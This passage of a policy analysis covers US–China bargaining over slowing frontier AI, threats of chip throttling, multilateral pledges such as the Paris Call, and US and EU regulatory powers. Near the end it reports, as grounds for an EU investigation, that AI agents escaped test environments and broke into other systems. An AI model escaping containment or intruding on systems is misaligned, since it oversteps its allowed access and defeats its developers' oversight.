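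Agreement is harder to reach if China expects its position to improve. If it expects its chance of winning to rise to 40% as its chip industry grows, it may hold out for the 36% it could demand later, while the United States would concede only 28% today. Rhodium Group's projections give China some reason to wait, since in one of them the American advantage in compute more than halves between 2027 and 2030. A greater fear of disaster could outweigh the incentive to wait. At a 30% risk of disaster, China could demand only 28% later, and the United States would concede up to 44% now.

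The model assumes that the two countries can divide the benefits in any proportion. They can divide profits, medicines or access to AI models this way, but they cannot both be the leading AI power. If China cares mostly about its rank, a generous share of the profits may not persuade it.

### Salib's proposal to threaten throttling

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, starts from the premise that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It argues that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal in which both countries slow down.

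In the bargaining model, a threat works by making refusal worse for China. If throttling cut China's chance of winning from 20% to 10%, China would accept as little as 9% of the benefits, and the division in proportion to compute would become acceptable to both sides. Throttling chips and rented compute would slow Chinese AI directly. Throttling trade more broadly would put more of China's economy at risk but would also hurt American companies and consumers.

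Either threat can succeed only if China believes that the United States will carry it out if China refuses and will stop if China agrees. The second may be harder to believe. Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls make an American slowdown safe. If so, Washington would want to keep them during a slowdown and could not offer to lift them in return for China joining. Inspections might resolve this conflict by giving the United States another way to make sure that China was not secretly catching up.

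The November rule shows how easily a bargaining tool can become permanent policy. BIS presented it as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions and did not offer to relax it if China accepted a limit on compute. China therefore has no reason to see it as an invitation to negotiate.

China can also make threats. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. The freeze of October 2025 suggests that Salib's plan could fail, since each side had put pressure on the other and both backed down without limiting AI. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation is one reason the United States may never fully commit to strict controls.

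The United States could probably put more pressure on China by threatening its access to rented compute than by threatening H200 sales, which China may not value. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the administration had offered China advanced chips for little in return, and that China did not even want them. There were few H200 orders, which fits that view. But Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad on a large scale, so they clearly wanted American compute even if their government wanted them to buy Chinese chips.

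Chinese officials may also doubt that an agreement would be good for them in the long run. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes telling a counterpart in Beijing that, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow needed over ten years to set up ways of coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The reply suggests that arms control, which Americans often cite as an encouraging precedent, may remind some Chinese officials of the Soviet collapse, though one remark cannot show what the Chinese leadership thinks.

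AI Frontiers proposes that the United States aim for a fixed advantage in compute instead of the largest possible one, partly by tying the quality of the chips it sells China to the quality of those China can make. A stable ratio would weaken China's reason to wait for a better deal. It would also keep China in second place for as long as it lasted, which Salib expects China to refuse. A common ceiling on training runs would avoid this problem because China could eventually reach it.

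The think tank IFP favours tighter controls for another reason, to give the United States more time and leverage. It would also use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare verification methods. At home, it proposes that government and industry build a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. These steps would be useful even if the two governments were not ready to negotiate a limit, because they would shorten the time needed to put one into effect. IFP thinks pacing need not slow AI overall, because developers could move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or serving customers.

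### Wider groups of countries and companies

Other governments have reason to doubt that the United States and China will look after their interests. ORF Middle East says that the two countries set the commercial pace while middle powers compete for supplies and access to models, and that a meeting between Trump and Xi left AI governance underspecified. Three initiatives in November 2026 involved more parties.

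On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call covers a large part of the frontier, since OpenAI and Anthropic used just under half of the five leading developers' compute in December 2025. But Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two governments that could most easily force OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their promises.

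The United States led a separate pact on supply chains that month. Such a pact can help its members control who receives chips. But it aims to secure supplies rather than limit the members' own use of chips, and could even help them build more clusters.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That is fast for diplomacy, but if the record for the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will more than triple before the deadline. Leicht and Singer note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the technology. The American government is also likely to resist, since Kratsios rejected "a globalist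 scheme of control" in September and the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Adding parties did not bring a stronger commitment on compute in any of these cases. The Paris Call went further than the US–China talks in one respect, because its signatories promised outside testing, whereas Trump and Xi mainly agreed to communicate. This does not show that sixteen parties can agree on more than two can, because the countries and companies with the strongest objections could simply not sign in Paris. A US–China agreement would fail if either country refused.

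The weak terms of the Paris Call are equally poor evidence that large groups weaken their promises, because several competing companies may have refused to sign anything stronger, however many countries took part. The comparison shows more clearly that the two governments with the most control over clusters have made the fewest promises about frontier AI, and that wider groups cannot make those promises for them.

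### Powers that governments could use at home

An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the American government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. The administration finished a framework for the reviews in early August but, according to Gioino, did not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. A full review could delay a release by a month, which is a third of the lowest estimate of American developers' lead over Chinese ones. The developer could keep training its next model during the review, so the order would slow customers' access more than it would slow research.

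Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The government separately asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 system to approved partners. The directive is the clearest case in these two years of a government stopping a frontier developer from doing something it wanted to do. But it applied to finished models, and Anthropic could still use its clusters to train others.

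Five Democratic senators objected that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Bresnick thought price was the main reason customers were already switching, but agreed that unpredictability made the problem worse. A compute limit could cause less such disruption if the government announced it in advance, since companies could keep selling their existing models.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.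 To enforce such a ban, inspectors would need to know what the largest clusters were doing, even if the ban did not cap compute.

The act, which could bind every known frontier-scale cluster, had not become law by early December. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, which may improve the prospects of some AI legislation. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

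The European Union has binding rules in force, but they do not limit how much compute a developer can use. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This threshold covers more companies than any proposal aimed only at the largest clusters.

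Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the law's scope.

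That dispute matters for any attempt to use European law to slow frontier AI. Supporters of pacing worry mostly about dangers that would arise inside a laboratory, while a developer is training a model or using it to build the next one, but the Commission's strongest penalty applies when the developer wants to sell the model in Europe. A company that expected a large advantage from using a model internally could delay its European release, pay any fine, and keep its American clusters running.
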